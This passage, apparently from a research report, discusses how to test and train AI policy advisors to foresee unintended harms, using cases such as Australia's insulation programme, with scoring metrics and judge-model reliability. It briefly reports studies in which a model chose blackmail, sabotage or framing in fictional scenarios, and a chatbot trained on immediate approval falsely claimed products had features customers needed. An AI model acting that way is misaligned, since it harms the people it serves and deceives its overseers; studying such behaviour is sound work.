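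The invented request for 100,000 homes closely resembles this programme, and its author knew how the programme ended. The illustrative rate of three bad jobs in ten is close to the 29% that the auditors reported. The list of 13 harms therefore doesn't show that the search method would have found them in 2009. The request is useful for explaining the method, but a tester should not use it to measure an advisor.

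### A probation reform and a vaccination campaign

Transforming Rehabilitation, the 2014 probation reform in England and Wales, shows how much a test case can depend on when experts judged the policy. The Ministry of Justice split the service in two and assigned lower-risk offenders to 21 private companies, which it paid partly by results. In 2016 the National Audit Office's *Ministry of Justice* credited the reform with restructuring probation on time and without major disruption, though it also listed operational problems. In March 2019 the office concluded in *Transforming Rehabilitation* that the ministry had "set itself up to fail". Only six of the companies had consistently met their targets for reducing reoffending.

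The best-known figure is a 22% rise in the number of reoffences per reoffender. Gilbert presents it as a result of the reform. But the National Audit Office measured it from 2011, three years before the reform, and included offenders whom the probation service did not supervise. Over the same period, the share of offenders who reoffended fell by 2.5 percentage points. The case record should therefore list the rise as an outcome, but not as a harm proven to result from the reform. The missed targets and the £467 million cost of ending the contracts early, which Gilbert also reports, are safer to list as harms.

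Gilbert also says the ministry went ahead despite a parliamentary committee's warning that the payment model could not work, but the committee gave that warning in 2016, after the 2014 decision. Clinks (2019) reports that in May 2019 the same committee criticised inadequate pilots and a timetable rushed to get contracts signed before the 2015 election. Those criticisms help to identify causes, but they came too late to count as warnings. A better entry for the test is the House of Commons Justice Committee's January 2014 report, which raised concerns about the pace of the reform and the lack of testing. It came before the service was split that June, but after the ministry announced the plan in 2013.

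In the American swine flu campaign of 1976, the worst harm was almost impossible to foresee, but a better option was available. A new strain infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one of them died. In March, President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country. The feared pandemic never came, and officials suspended the campaign in December because about one extra person per 100,000 vaccinated had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis. By then, more than 40 million people had received the vaccine.

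The health secretary in the next administration, Joseph Califano, commissioned a review from Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who published it in 1978. Nobody could have estimated the risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome from the evidence available in March 1976. But at least one scientific adviser had raised the possibility of making the vaccine and storing it until the virus spread. Officials raised the serious objection that flu might spread faster than clinics could vaccinate people. Neustadt and Fineberg criticised them for deciding more than they had to at that stage, and for not planning when to reconsider. If the record listed only named harms, an advisor would get no credit for suggesting the stockpile, so it should also include the smaller options that people proposed at the time.

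### Hindsight bias

People who know how something ended tend to overestimate how predictable it was. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, then estimate the probability of four possible outcomes. People who did not know the outcome gave a British victory a probability of about 34% on average, compared with about 57% among those told that the British had won. Groups told that a different outcome had occurred also gave that outcome a higher probability than people who did not know the result. In a further experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they did not know the result, and the bias remained.

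Knowing the outcome also distorts memory. Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to predict the results of President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. When participants later believed an event had happened, they tended to remember giving it a higher probability than they really had. This is why the record of the meeting on 18 February 2009 is better evidence than later testimony about it. SBS reports that the manufacturer's representative told the Royal Commission he had been warned not to "rock the boat". He may well be right, but the meeting record proves only that he mentioned the deaths.

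The coroner concluded that the dangers "should have been foreseen". The dated warnings support his conclusion, but they look clearer on their own than they did at the time, among all the others. Manufacturers were criticising one another's products, so an official could easily have taken a warning about foil for a sales tactic. The consultants also warned that poor take-up might leave 500 million dollars unspent, but the opposite happened. If the record leaves out such false alarms, the right warning will look much easier to pick out than it was.

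Asking case writers to ignore what they know will not remove hindsight bias. In 1977 Paul Slovic and Fischhoff found that having people explain how the result could have gone the other way reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. A stronger precaution is to have people who don't know the outcome judge what was foreseeable. The tester can give several of them the evidence from the decision date and a list that mixes the real harms with an equal number of invented ones, then ask how likely each seems. If they rate the real harms no higher than the invented ones, an advisor that misses the real harms has not made an obvious mistake.

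### Policies that worked and fears that did not come true

The cases above are all disasters, so an advisor that predicted deaths, fraud and ruin for every proposal would do well on them. The test therefore also needs control cases, which are policies that worked or whose feared harms did not appear.

The most useful controls are policies that closely resemble a failed one. *Analysing policy success and failure* (Casey, 2024) compares the insulation programme with an Australian scheme that gave pensioners free television set-top boxes and antennas. Both began at about the same time, had similar designs and sent workers into ceilings and onto roofs, but the television scheme was more successful. An advisor that gives both schemes the same warnings with the same confidence has missed what made the insulation programme more dangerous.

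Smoke-free laws are a good control, meaning a case where the feared harm mostly did not appear. Owners of bars and restaurants predicted heavy losses. In 2003 Michelle Scollo and colleagues reviewed 97 studies and found that the best-designed ones reported either no loss of trade or a gain. The test should record that trade held up overall, because some pubs may still have lost customers. England alone would be a poor control because its law took effect in 2007, when pubs were already closing, and a recession began the next year. Another possible control is Britain's national minimum wage, which began in 1999. Opponents predicted large job losses, but the Low Pay Commission, which advises on the rate, found little sign of them.

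A feared harm may also fail to appear because somebody acted on the warning. Programmers spent years correcting software before January 2000, so the warnings may have been sound even though few systems failed that month. The tester should check for such precautions before treating a case as a false alarm.

The tester can avoid choosing controls that favour a particular conclusion by fixing the selection rule before looking at any results. For example, the rule could be to follow every programme above a certain cost in a single year's budget. Many of these cases would be dull and poorly documented, but that is true of most policies.

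### Famous stories and disputed cases

Popular examples of policies that backfired are often poorly documented. In the best-known story, British officials in Delhi paid a bounty for dead cobras, people bred cobras to collect it, and the breeders released them when the payments stopped. The economist Horst Siebert named the "cobra effect" after this story in 2001, but historians have not found good evidence that it happened. The 1902 bounty on rats in Hanoi is better documented. The historian Michael Vann used French colonial records to show that people cut off rats' tails for the reward and let the animals go. But a model has probably read both stories many times, so neither would test its foresight.

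Experts also disagree about well-documented cases, as they did about the cats on Macquarie Island. The tester can have two people fill in each record separately and show where they disagree. If experts agree on the harm but dispute its cause, the advisor should get credit for any explanation that a serious expert holds. If they disagree about whether the harm occurred, the case is a better test of how an advisor describes uncertainty than of whether it foresees harm.

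### Keeping the outcome away from the model

A current model's training data almost certainly includes accounts of the four deaths in Australia. When the model warns of electrocution, it may be repeating the Royal Commission's findings instead of reasoning from the request. This is leakage, meaning the model has access, through its training data or the prompt, to the outcome it is supposed to foresee. Recalling past disasters is useful to an official, but it prevents a tester from telling whether the advisor could foresee a new one.

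Telling the model to pretend it is 2009 does not reliably stop it from using later knowledge. In 2025, Alejandro Lopez-Lira and colleagues tested models on past economic and financial data and found that the models could recall many exact figures, even when told to use only information from before a given date. When names were hidden, the models could often still work out the company or the period from small clues.

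The insulation programme is hard to disguise. A tester could move it to an invented country and change its size and currency, but the foil, metal staples and live cables that make the deaths foreseeable also identify the case. Removing them would make the test unfair. The tester should at least ask the model, in a separate conversation, whether the disguised case resembles a real one, and exclude any case it identifies. It also helps to write a second version without the dangerous detail, such as one where an electrician disconnects the power to every house first. If the model still predicts electrocutions with the same confidence, it is probably recalling the real case.

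Another remedy is to use a model trained only on text from before the decision. Songrun He, Linying Lv and colleagues built a series of such models in 2025, with cutoffs starting in 1999. In predicting share prices from news, the models did about as well as a much larger ordinary model, which suggests that leakage mattered little for that task. But these models are small, and drafting a national insulation programme is much harder. If one missed the danger, we would learn little about the advisor a government would actually use.

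### PolicyCast and its dates

PolicyCast, from September 2026, is the most relevant attempt to control dates in policy forecasting. Le, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs*, collected 1,260 AI policies and 711 expert analyses of them. Models predict whether a bill will pass, whom a policy will affect, and whether each group will gain or lose, and are supposed to see only evidence dated before the decision. For the predictions about affected groups, the training examples come from policies before 2024 and the test uses later ones, starting with those from 2024. Le and colleagues also deleted phrases such as "signed into law" from the policy summaries and kept official outcomes separate from experts' opinions.

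Even so, some later information may have reached the models. The researchers checked 320 earlier events meant as background on 50 policies. They found supporting quotations for 289, but 229 of the events they kept cited analyses published after the bill's date. Even if an event came before the bill, an analyst who knows the outcome tends to pick events that turned out to matter. When models received events of this kind, their accuracy in predicting whether bills would pass rose from 0.80 to 0.89, where 0.50 is chance, and some of that gain could come from hindsight. A simple rule based on whether the bill was American federal legislation scored 0.86 without using the text.

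Of the three main models tested with prompts alone, only GPT-3.5, whose stated cutoff is September 2021, clearly predates the test policies. The other two showed knowledge of later events when Le and colleagues questioned them directly. But GPT-3.5 best predicted which groups would gain or lose, scoring 0.77 out of 1 against 0.71 for each of the others. If leakage had driven those results, the models with more recent knowledge should have scored higher.

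PolicyCast would need different labels to test warnings about unintended consequences. Its current labels mostly record who experts expected to gain or lose, and a language model extracted many of them from the experts' articles. In a sample labelled by hand, two annotators agreed on 72% of cases. A tester could keep PolicyCast's dated evidence and replace the labels with harms documented in later audits and inquiries.

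### Testing on policies whose results are still unknown

The safest remedy for leakage is to use policies whose effects appear after the model's training ends, as Vivalt did with trials. The model must have no web access, or only an archive frozen on the decision date. The main drawback is the long wait for results. In Australia, the first installer death came three and a half months after the main phase began, the auditors reported a year after that, and the Royal Commission reported in 2014. If a similar policy were announced today, developers would probably replace the model that gave the advice before a full inquiry was complete.

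A government can start by running its advisor on each large programme when it is announced and storing the answers where nobody can edit them. Early inspections and accident reports will show within a year or two whether some of the warnings were right, and later audits can check others. Until then, testing the advisor on older cases can reveal obvious faults in its answers, such as a plan that never mentions the workers. The tester should report results separately for cases the model recognises and cases it does not.

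## Scoring an advisor's warnings against what happened

A single overall score for how well an advisor's answer matches the case record would not show how the advisor failed. It may have been unable to identify a harm, left out a harm it could identify, or listed the harm among dozens of others, where it is easy to miss.

### Asking three times

The tester puts three questions to the advisor in the same conversation:

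1. The original request, with no mention of risks or side effects. The reply is the uncued answer.
2. One neutral follow-up, such as "Is there anything else I should know before I take this to the minister?"
3. A direct question, such as "What side effects could this policy have, and how would each come about?"

The tester asks all three questions in every case, even when the answer given without cues looks good, because an answer that covers fires may still leave out fraud. Suppose, hypothetically, that the retrospectives document 100 harms across all the cases.

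| When the advisor first names the harm | Harms | Likely fault | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the uncued answer | 45 | None | None needed |
| After the neutral follow-up | 15 | It leaves out things it can easily produce | Clearer instructions on what to volunteer |
| After the direct question | 25 | It doesn't look for side effects unless asked | A search for harms before every answer |
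| Never | 15 | It lacks the knowledge or can't work out the cause | Better evidence, a stronger model or local experts |

The uncued score matters most in practice, because an official who types only the request gets just the 45 and misses another 40 that the advisor could have named.

The gaps can't fully show whether the model was unaware of a risk or left it out. A direct question is a cue, so the model may have thought of damp only when asked. *Physical-Hazard Evaluation of Reasoning in Large Language Models*, a small 2026 pilot that used a similar design for everyday physical dangers, acknowledges this problem. The model's reasoning may settle some cases if the tester can read it.

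Two other parts of the pilot's design are worth copying. It included requests that seemed dangerous only because of a common misconception, and it counted a warning about that danger as an error. It also scored a stock reply, which advised care and professional help, by the same method. A tester of policy advice can likewise score the stock warning "This programme may have unintended consequences", which should score zero.

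### Recall, precision and severity

Recall is the share of the documented harms that the advisor named. Precision is the share of its flags that match a documented harm. Severity-weighted recall counts serious harms for more:

recall = documented harms matched / all documented harms

precision = flags that match a documented harm / all flags

weighted recall = weight of the harms matched / weight of all documented harms

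Suppose a retrospective lists five harms with weights of 5, 3, 1, 1 and 1, which add up to 11.

| Answer | Recall | Weighted recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight flags, three of which match (weights 5, 1, 1) | 60% | 64% | 37.5% |
| Eight flags, four of which match (weights 3, 1, 1, 1) | 80% | 55% | 50% |
| 40 flags, five of which match (all the harms) | 100% | 100% | 12.5% |

If the harm with a weight of 5 is an installer's death, the answer in the second row failed to warn of a death, yet it has higher recall and precision than the answer above it. Only weighted recall reflects this failure. The weights are value judgements, so people who haven't seen the answers should set them, and the tester should report missed deaths separately.

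The 40-flag answer has perfect recall, but few officials would find the important warnings in it. *Second-Order Policy Effects as State Transitions* (Shu, 2026) shows the same trade-off on 96 policy cases. A rule-based simulator that flagged all seven types of risk in every case had 100% recall and 42% precision. When it could name only the two most prominent types, recall fell to 74% and precision rose to 79%. No outside experts coded the cases and the simulator isn't a language model, so we can't infer from these figures how well a chatbot would do.

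Officials act on only a few warnings, so the tester should score both the first three flags and the whole answer. *Tree-of-Concerns* (2026) describes a system for finding weaknesses that research papers don't admit, and scores it by how many known weaknesses its top criticisms find. The system found 11.5% with its first criticism, 27.2% with its first five and 36.1% with its first ten.

An advisor's score also depends on how many warnings it may give. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists judged 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers, most of them from *Nature Communications*. The criticisms came from human reviewers and three AI models. In a benchmark built from the study, GPT-5.4 found 27% of the human reviewers' best criticisms when it could make five criticisms, and 42% when it could make 15, with no loss of precision. Any comparison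 of advisors should therefore set the same limit for each.

### Flags that match nothing

In the first answer above, five of the eight flags match no documented harm. Some may be wrong. Others may describe harms that officials averted because somebody gave them the same warning, or harms that happened but that nobody recorded. A flag may also have been reasonable even though the harm did not happen, since a harm with a 20% chance of happening will not happen four times in five.

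Kim and colleagues' results suggest that treating every unmatched flag as an error would be misleading. The scientists judged 82% of the AI criticisms that no human reviewer had raised to be correct, compared with 84% of those that matched a human's. The share of sound flags may be lower for policy advice, because a risk in a policy is harder to confirm than a fault in a paper.

The tester can ask experts to judge the unmatched flags using only the evidence from the decision date. If they accept three of the five, precision rises from 37.5% to 75%. The tester should publish both figures, because the lower one doesn't depend on the experts' opinion. Expert review may be the only option in fields with no agreed right answer, such as life cycle assessment, which adds up a product's environmental effects from raw materials to disposal. In *An Expert-grounded benchmark of General Purpose LLMs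 in LCA* (Donaldson, Balaji and colleagues, 2025), 17 practitioners reviewed answers without knowing which model wrote them and found inaccurate or misleading information in 37%.

Experts may also approve too many flags, so the tester should mix in some that are known to be false. *One note in three* (2026), an audit of AI software that writes up medical consultations, shows why the tester must be sure they are false. A physician upheld 20 of the 21 errors that the audit's panel had confirmed, but also all nine possible errors that the panel had rejected. The result doesn't show whether the panel was too strict or the physician too lenient. The sample was also small, and 20 out of 21 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 77% to 99%.

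Missed harms need sorting too, because some were not foreseeable. One version of the system in *Tree-of-Concerns* found 45% of the weaknesses that reviewers had raised at the time, but only 32% of those that later papers pointed out. Of the weaknesses that every method missed, 42% required knowledge of later work. A tester should report recall on the harms that the case record marks as knowable and count the rest separately.

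Planted flaws give a cleaner measure of recall. The tester takes a programme that worked, removes one safeguard, such as the electrician's visit before anyone enters a roof, and sees whether the advisor notices. *To Err Is Human* (2025) tested an AI checker of research papers, which found 60% of 90 planted mistakes. When people examined 316 mistakes the checker had reported in real papers, 83% were genuine. A missing safeguard may be hard to notice. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) planted 100 errors in papers, and all the systems struggled with omissions.

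### Scoring probabilities

When flags carry probabilities, the tester can use the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the harm happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is perfect, and lower is better.

| Flag | p | Happened? | (p − o)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installers' prices rise by more than 10% | 0.8 | Yes | 0.04 |
| More than one treated home in ten is damp after a winter | 0.6 | Yes | 0.16 |
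| Fraud takes more than 1% of the budget | 0.3 | Yes | 0.49 |
| Insulation starts more than 50 fires | 0.1 | No | 0.01 |

The advisor's average is 0.175, only slightly better than the 0.1875 someone would get by saying 75% each time, knowing only that three in four of these harms happen. The result looks better against the 0.25 from saying 50% every time, because that guess ignores how often the harms happen.

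The Brier score ignores harms that the advisor never mentioned. To correct for this, the tester can ask every advisor, after it has given its own warnings, for a probability on the same list of real and invented harms. The score is also a poor measure of forecasts about rare disasters. If nobody dies, the scores of an advisor that put the chance of a death at 1% and one that put it at 0.1% differ by only about 0.0001. If officials changed the plan because of a warning, the tester should leave that warning out of the score, since it was a forecast about the original plan.

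### Does the advice separate good policies from bad ones?

To check that the advisor doesn't give every policy the same grave warnings, the tester asks it for the probability of serious harm from each of, say, 20 policies that failed and 20 that worked, then compares each failure with each success. If the advisor gave the failed policy the higher probability in 260 of the 400 pairs, it ranked 65% of them correctly, compared with 50% expected from guessing. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a similar test built from 1,099 machine-learning research proposals that reviewers had rated for soundness.

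The mix of cases affects how well an advisor scores. Shu scored simple rules such as "always recommend a pilot". That rule would have been correct 78% of the time in an earlier version of the benchmark, where a pilot was usually the right answer. It scored 25% once each of the four possible recommendations was right equally often.

### Does the advice change with the default?

The tester also writes each case in two versions. In one, the government hasn't decided whether to start the programme. In the other, the programme starts on Monday unless somebody stops it. Everything else has to stay the same, including the cost of stopping, so nobody has signed a contract or hired staff in either version. The tester words half the questions so that "yes" means inaction, and can then report the consistency, omission bias and action bias rates defined earlier. The advisor should also raise the same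 flags in both versions, since a risk of fire doesn't depend on which choice is the default.

### Who decides what counts as a match

All these scores depend on someone deciding whether a flag matches a documented harm. Kim and colleagues treated two criticisms as matching if they concerned the same part of a paper and made the same point about it. For policy, a flag should count as a match only if it names the same harm, to the same people, through the same cause. A warning about "quality issues" doesn't match damp, and a warning about foil doesn't match the death of the boy who was laying fibreglass.

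*RadMatch* (2026), a system that compares radiology reports finding by finding, sometimes split one clinical judgement into several findings and sometimes accepted a loose match when the description was wrong. Both mistakes could easily recur in scoring an advisor's warnings. Raters should merge warnings that have the same cause and the same victim before counting them.

Two raters should match the flags separately, without knowing which advisor wrote them. Raw agreement between them can be flattering. Suppose they look at 100 pairs of flags and harms, and each rater finds ten matches, but only five are the same. They agree on those five and on 85 non-matches, or 90% of the pairs. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

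κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement here is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, so κ is 0.08 / 0.18, or 0.44, where 1 is perfect. But κ can also understate agreement when one answer is very common. Kim's scientists agreed on whether a criticism was correct 86% of the time, but κ was only 0.28 because nearly all the criticisms were correct. Gwet's AC1, another correction for chance, gave 0.82. The tester should publish the counts so readers can see why the measures differ.

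### Using a model as the judge

Comparing every flag with every harm takes a lot of work, so testers often use a language model to do it. Kim and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to compare 65,704 pairs of criticisms. It correctly classified 87.1% of the matches and 96.8% of the non-matches in a set of 164 pairs that people had labelled.

Even that error rate could distort a policy test. Eight flags and five harms make 40 pairs, and if 37 of them are non-matches, the judge would wrongly accept about one. Forty flags would make 200 pairs, and even if none truly matched, the judge would accept about six, perhaps enough to credit the advisor with most of the five harms. Kim and colleagues corrected their totals for such errors, but a correction doesn't show which matches are false. People should therefore check every match the judge reports, since there are few of them, and a sample of the pairs it rejects.

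Judging whether an unmatched flag was a fair warning is harder. Four papers compare model judges with people on open-ended expert work. *SLR-Eval* (2026) uses software designs checked against written criteria, *InsightPro* (2026) uses research ideas, and *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) uses pairs of research reports. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) uses pairs of proposals for AI safety research.

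| Source | Measure | Model with expert | Expert with expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SLR-Eval* | κ | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| *InsightPro* | Correlation | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| *The Alien Space of Science* | Same choice | 68% | 58% |
| Baig and colleagues | Same choice | 60% (best model) | 77% (estimate) |

Model judges match experts in the first three rows, but agreement is high only where the judge had written criteria. The 68% comes from only ten pairs of reports. In *InsightPro*, soundness was the only quality on which the model agreed with experts less than they agreed with one another. It is also the quality closest to what a tester needs to know about an unmatched flag. Agreement among experts also depends on procedure. Among Baig's researchers, it rose from 53% to 68% when they discussed their disagreements and the team kept only confident judgements, and the 77% is for proposals they had scored far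 apart.

This suggests splitting the work between models and experts. Models can do the first round of matching, because the case record works like a marking scheme. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found that small and large judge models gave the same exam answers the same scores when they had a marking scheme, and that scores were higher and differed more between judges without one. Experts should decide whether the unmatched flags were sound, and discuss their disagreements before making a final decision.

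Agreement among several models is weak evidence that they are right. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites research on more than 350 models in which the larger and more accurate ones tended to make the same mistakes, even when they came from different companies. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), five models agreed with people nearly as well as people agreed with each other on one set of questions about culture, but only 58% and 66% as well on two more subjective scales. Repeating the test with the same judge doesn't help much. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges and found two that almost always repeated their verdicts but often favoured an answer because of whether it came first or second.

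### What 40 cases can show

If an advisor names the main harm in 24 of 40 cases, its recall is 60%, with a 95% margin of

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 40) = 0.15

or 15 percentage points either way. The true figure could be 45% or 75%. A margin of five points would take about 370 cases, more than most testers could document well.

Counting several harms per case reduces the margin of error less than the number of harms suggests, because an advisor that overlooks one harm in a case often overlooks the others as well. Forty cases with five harms each give 200 harms. If the correlation between harms in the same case is 0.5, those 200 are equivalent to only 200 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 67 independent harms, and the margin is 12 points instead of the seven that 200 independent harms would give. Running the same 40 cases ten times shows how much the answers vary, but it doesn't add any cases.

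Forty cases are enough to reveal a large gap, such as an advisor naming 45% of the harms unasked and 85% when asked directly, but too few to rank two similar advisors. Suppose one advisor finds the main harm in 28 cases and the other in 24, with nine cases that only the first got right and five that only the second did. Two equally good advisors would differ by at least that much about four times in ten.

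### Comparing the advisor with people

A recall of 60% could be excellent or poor, depending on what a competent person would have found. In Kim's study, one human reviewer raised 26% of the criticisms that another reviewer of the same paper had made. An AI reviewer raised 27%, which might have looked like failure without the human figure for comparison.

In the Weibo benchmark by Fan and colleagues, twelve people answered the same 40 policy forecasting questions as the models. The people averaged 50%, GPT-6 Astra 67%, and the other three models between 39% and 53%. The questions were based on only five rule changes, so one or two of those changes could account for much of Astra's lead.

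The comparison group should include officials who write such plans and specialists in the field. They receive the same request and dated evidence as the advisor, answer the same three questions in the same order, and have the same limit on flags. The tester records how long they take. People can remember outcomes too, so it is better to recruit those who are too young or live too far away to know the case, and to ask them afterwards whether they recognised it. Someone should then rewrite every answer as a plain list of flags, because raters might otherwise recognise a chatbot's style.

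The tester should also have some officials work with the advisor, since governments intend to use it that way. Together they may find more than either would alone. In Kim's study, no human reviewer had raised about a quarter of the AI models' criticisms. Adding a second AI model would probably help less, because a criticism from one model matched a criticism from another about 21% of the time, compared with 3% for two human reviewers. Each group should say which option it would choose, so the tester can see whether the warnings changed any decisions.

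## Training a model to flag consequences well

Developers usually turn a language model into an assistant by asking people which of two answers they prefer, then training the model to give more answers like the preferred ones. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), can discourage the model from giving warnings, because people judge the answers before any consequences appear. Someone comparing two insulation plans may well find one promising 100,000 warm homes more helpful than one warning that the region can reach only 40,000 and that some may turn out damp.

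*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) points out that developers collect this feedback during the conversation, so training favours whatever gets immediate approval. *Position* (2026) adds that developers rarely measure longer-term outcomes, which are also hard to turn into a training signal. An experiment with shopping advice shows how harmful training on immediate approval can be.

### Rating advice after the outcome

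In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) distinguish two ways of valuing advice. Its foresight value is how well users expect things to turn out, given what they believe after the conversation. A chatbot can raise this by making them too optimistic. Its hindsight value is how well things turn out in a simulation without access to the conversation. The advice can affect the simulated result only by changing what users decide.

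In Liang and colleagues' method, a simulated customer talks to the chatbot and makes a choice, and a language model simulates what happens next. An evaluator judges which of two conversations was better only after this simulation. They tested the method on shopping, choosing a restaurant and choosing an online course. The chatbot was given the price and eight features of each of three options, while the customer had to ask about them. A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the customer and the evaluator and ran the simulation.

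True utility was 0 if the customer chose nothing and −1 if the choice failed to meet the customer's requirement. Otherwise it was the lowest price of a suitable option divided by the price paid. A customer who pays $1,500 for a suitable television when another costs $1,200 gets 0.8. These are the results for Llama 2 7B in the shopping setting, with satisfaction also on a scale from −1 to 1:

| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction | True utility |
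|---|---|---|
| Before the outcome | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After an outcome simulated by Llama 3.1 70B | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After an outcome simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

During training on immediate feedback, satisfaction rose while true utility fell, both here and in the other two settings. In one example, the chatbot trained this way told a customer who needed 8K resolution that two televisions had it, when neither did. The chatbot trained with hindsight said that none of the options had it.

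A study with 200 people gave similar results. They rated the chatbot trained on immediate feedback 3.74 out of 5 before learning whether their purchase met the requirement, and 2.65 afterwards. The hindsight-trained chatbot scored 3.69 before and 3.71 afterwards. The regret rate, based on whether buyers returned the item, was 64% with immediate feedback training and 23% with hindsight training.

Shopping advice is very different from policy advice. The chatbot was given the correct answer and only had to report it honestly, but nobody gives a policy advisor a list of consequences that includes damp. A bad purchase also harmed only the buyer, and the simulation could show that harm immediately. When an insulation programme goes wrong, much of the harm falls on tenants and installers, sometimes years later.

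The weaker simulator worked nearly as well because its mistakes didn't depend on what the chatbot had said, so training didn't reward the chatbot for misleading people. But that independence doesn't help when the simulator lacks relevant knowledge. If it doesn't account for the damp that filling rain-soaked walls can cause, every simulated home stays dry, and evaluators will prefer the advisor that gave no warning.

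In the human study, people who bought nothing received no further information. A policy version built the same way would show evaluators the damp in insulated homes but not the illness in homes that stayed cold, so it could teach the advisor to favour inaction. The simulation should show the outcomes of both acting and not acting for everyone affected.

### Simulating what follows from advice

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reactive Safety*, apply a similar idea to the wider effects of a model's advice. Their method has seven steps:

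1. The model writes a first answer to a request.
2. A language model lists events that could follow if somebody acted on the answer, then events that could follow from those, one level at a time. Programmers call this breadth-first search.
3. It tags each event's likelihood and severity as low, medium or high, and its timing as days, months or years.
4. The search stops at a fixed depth, or when every event on the latest level is unlikely.
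5. The method ranks the events by likelihood and severity, names the groups that the top ones would affect, and has the model describe each group's concerns.
6. The first model revises its answer in the light of this feedback.
7. Preference training teaches it to favour revised answers over first ones, so that later it can answer well without running the search.

For the insulation request, one chain might run from grants to new firms, hurried crews, damp homes and asthma. If each event leads to three others, there are 120 events by the fourth level, so the search has to drop some. If it ranks them by likelihood, it could drop an installer's death, which is unlikely in any one programme. The arrows also run only forward in time, so the method can't represent a feedback loop. The loop in which repairs lengthen the waiting list would appear, at best, as the same few events repeating down a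 chain.

Sun and colleagues wrote 100 requests that looked harmless but could indirectly cause harm. The method was over 20% better at recognising them. They also tested it on three existing sets of safety prompts. The table shows how often GPT-4o, as judge, preferred the revised answers of Vicuna 13B, an open model, to answers produced in other ways.

| Compared with | AdvBench | SafeRLHF | WildGuardMix |
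|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning step by step | 95% | 83% | 61% |
| Picking the best of several answers | 95% | 77% | 52% |
| Debate among several models | 92% | 76% | 54% |

These figures are for the first six steps, without the training. The trained model also beat the alternatives, but generally by smaller margins and with more ties.

AdvBench consists of plainly harmful requests, such as how to frame somebody for a crime, and the other two sets contain many like them. A win on these requests often means a firmer refusal, which wouldn't help an official who asks for an insulation plan. The models are also old. When GPT-4o mini both wrote the answers and projected the events, its win rates against debate were 99%, 61% and 50%, so the stronger model gained less on two of the three sets, and newer models might gain even less.

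A bigger gap is that nobody compared the projected events with real outcomes, except in one case. Sun and colleagues presented the Volkswagen emissions scandal as a request from an engineer, with the names and the year removed. The model's first answer helped design the cheating software, and its revised answer warned against it after the search projected investigations and public anger. But the request still described the trick that made the scandal famous, so the model may have recognised it. In the faulty chains of events that they examined, 72% of the errors were about what causes what.

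The training step always counts the revised answer as better, so no example teaches the model that its first answer was fine. The model could easily learn that more caution is always an improvement.

### Principles and the reasons for them

A developer can also train a model on written principles, as Anthropic does with *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). Two experiments from May 2026 suggest that explaining the principles matters more than showing the right behaviour.

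In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) placed Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could reach its goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing somebody for a crime. It did so 22% of the time. Training on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant passed up such opportunities reduced the rate only to 15%. When the assistant in the transcripts also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on conversations in which the model advised users facing an ethical dilemma eventually worked as well as the largest set of these transcripts. This training used one twenty-eighth as much text and led to better results on a broader assessment of behaviour.

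In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing the principles before showing them examples. In similar tests, the two stages together cut misbehaviour from 68% to 5% in one Qwen model and from 54% to 7% in another. Adding reasons to a short list of rules helped, as did adding more detailed rules, but reasons further reduced how often a model twisted a rule to justify a harmful act. In the older Qwen model, this rate fell from 20% to 2% with reasons and to 12% with extra rules.

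The training text for a policy advisor should therefore give the reason along with the instruction, as in "name the people who bear the harm, because they can't object when the official reads the plan". But these experiments tested whether a model does something it should know is wrong, and an advisor often misses a side effect because it lacks the knowledge or doesn't search well enough. In the three-question test, training on principles might get an advisor to volunteer harms that it now mentions only after a follow-up question, but it probably won't help with harms the advisor never names.

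### Expert rubrics as rewards

A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for judging answers to one request. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a model grade answers to medical questions against rubrics and used the grades as the reward in training. They tested the trained models on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors.

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
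|---|---|
| One overall rating, no rubric | 23.9% |
| One overall rating, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric by doctors | 34.8% |
| Rubric by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

A fixed list of general criteria, such as "the response is concise", did worse than lists written for each question. So a criterion like "considers unintended consequences" would probably teach the advisor little. A rubric for the Australian programme could include whether the answer warns that installers may touch live wiring, and whether it tells them to switch off the power first.

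*Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes expert-written rubrics as prohibitively expensive and warns that models tend to write criteria with little connection to the facts of the task. Retrospectives ease both problems because an inquiry has already paid the experts and established the facts. A model can draft the criteria from the case record, and a specialist can correct them.

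### Rewards from resolved forecasts

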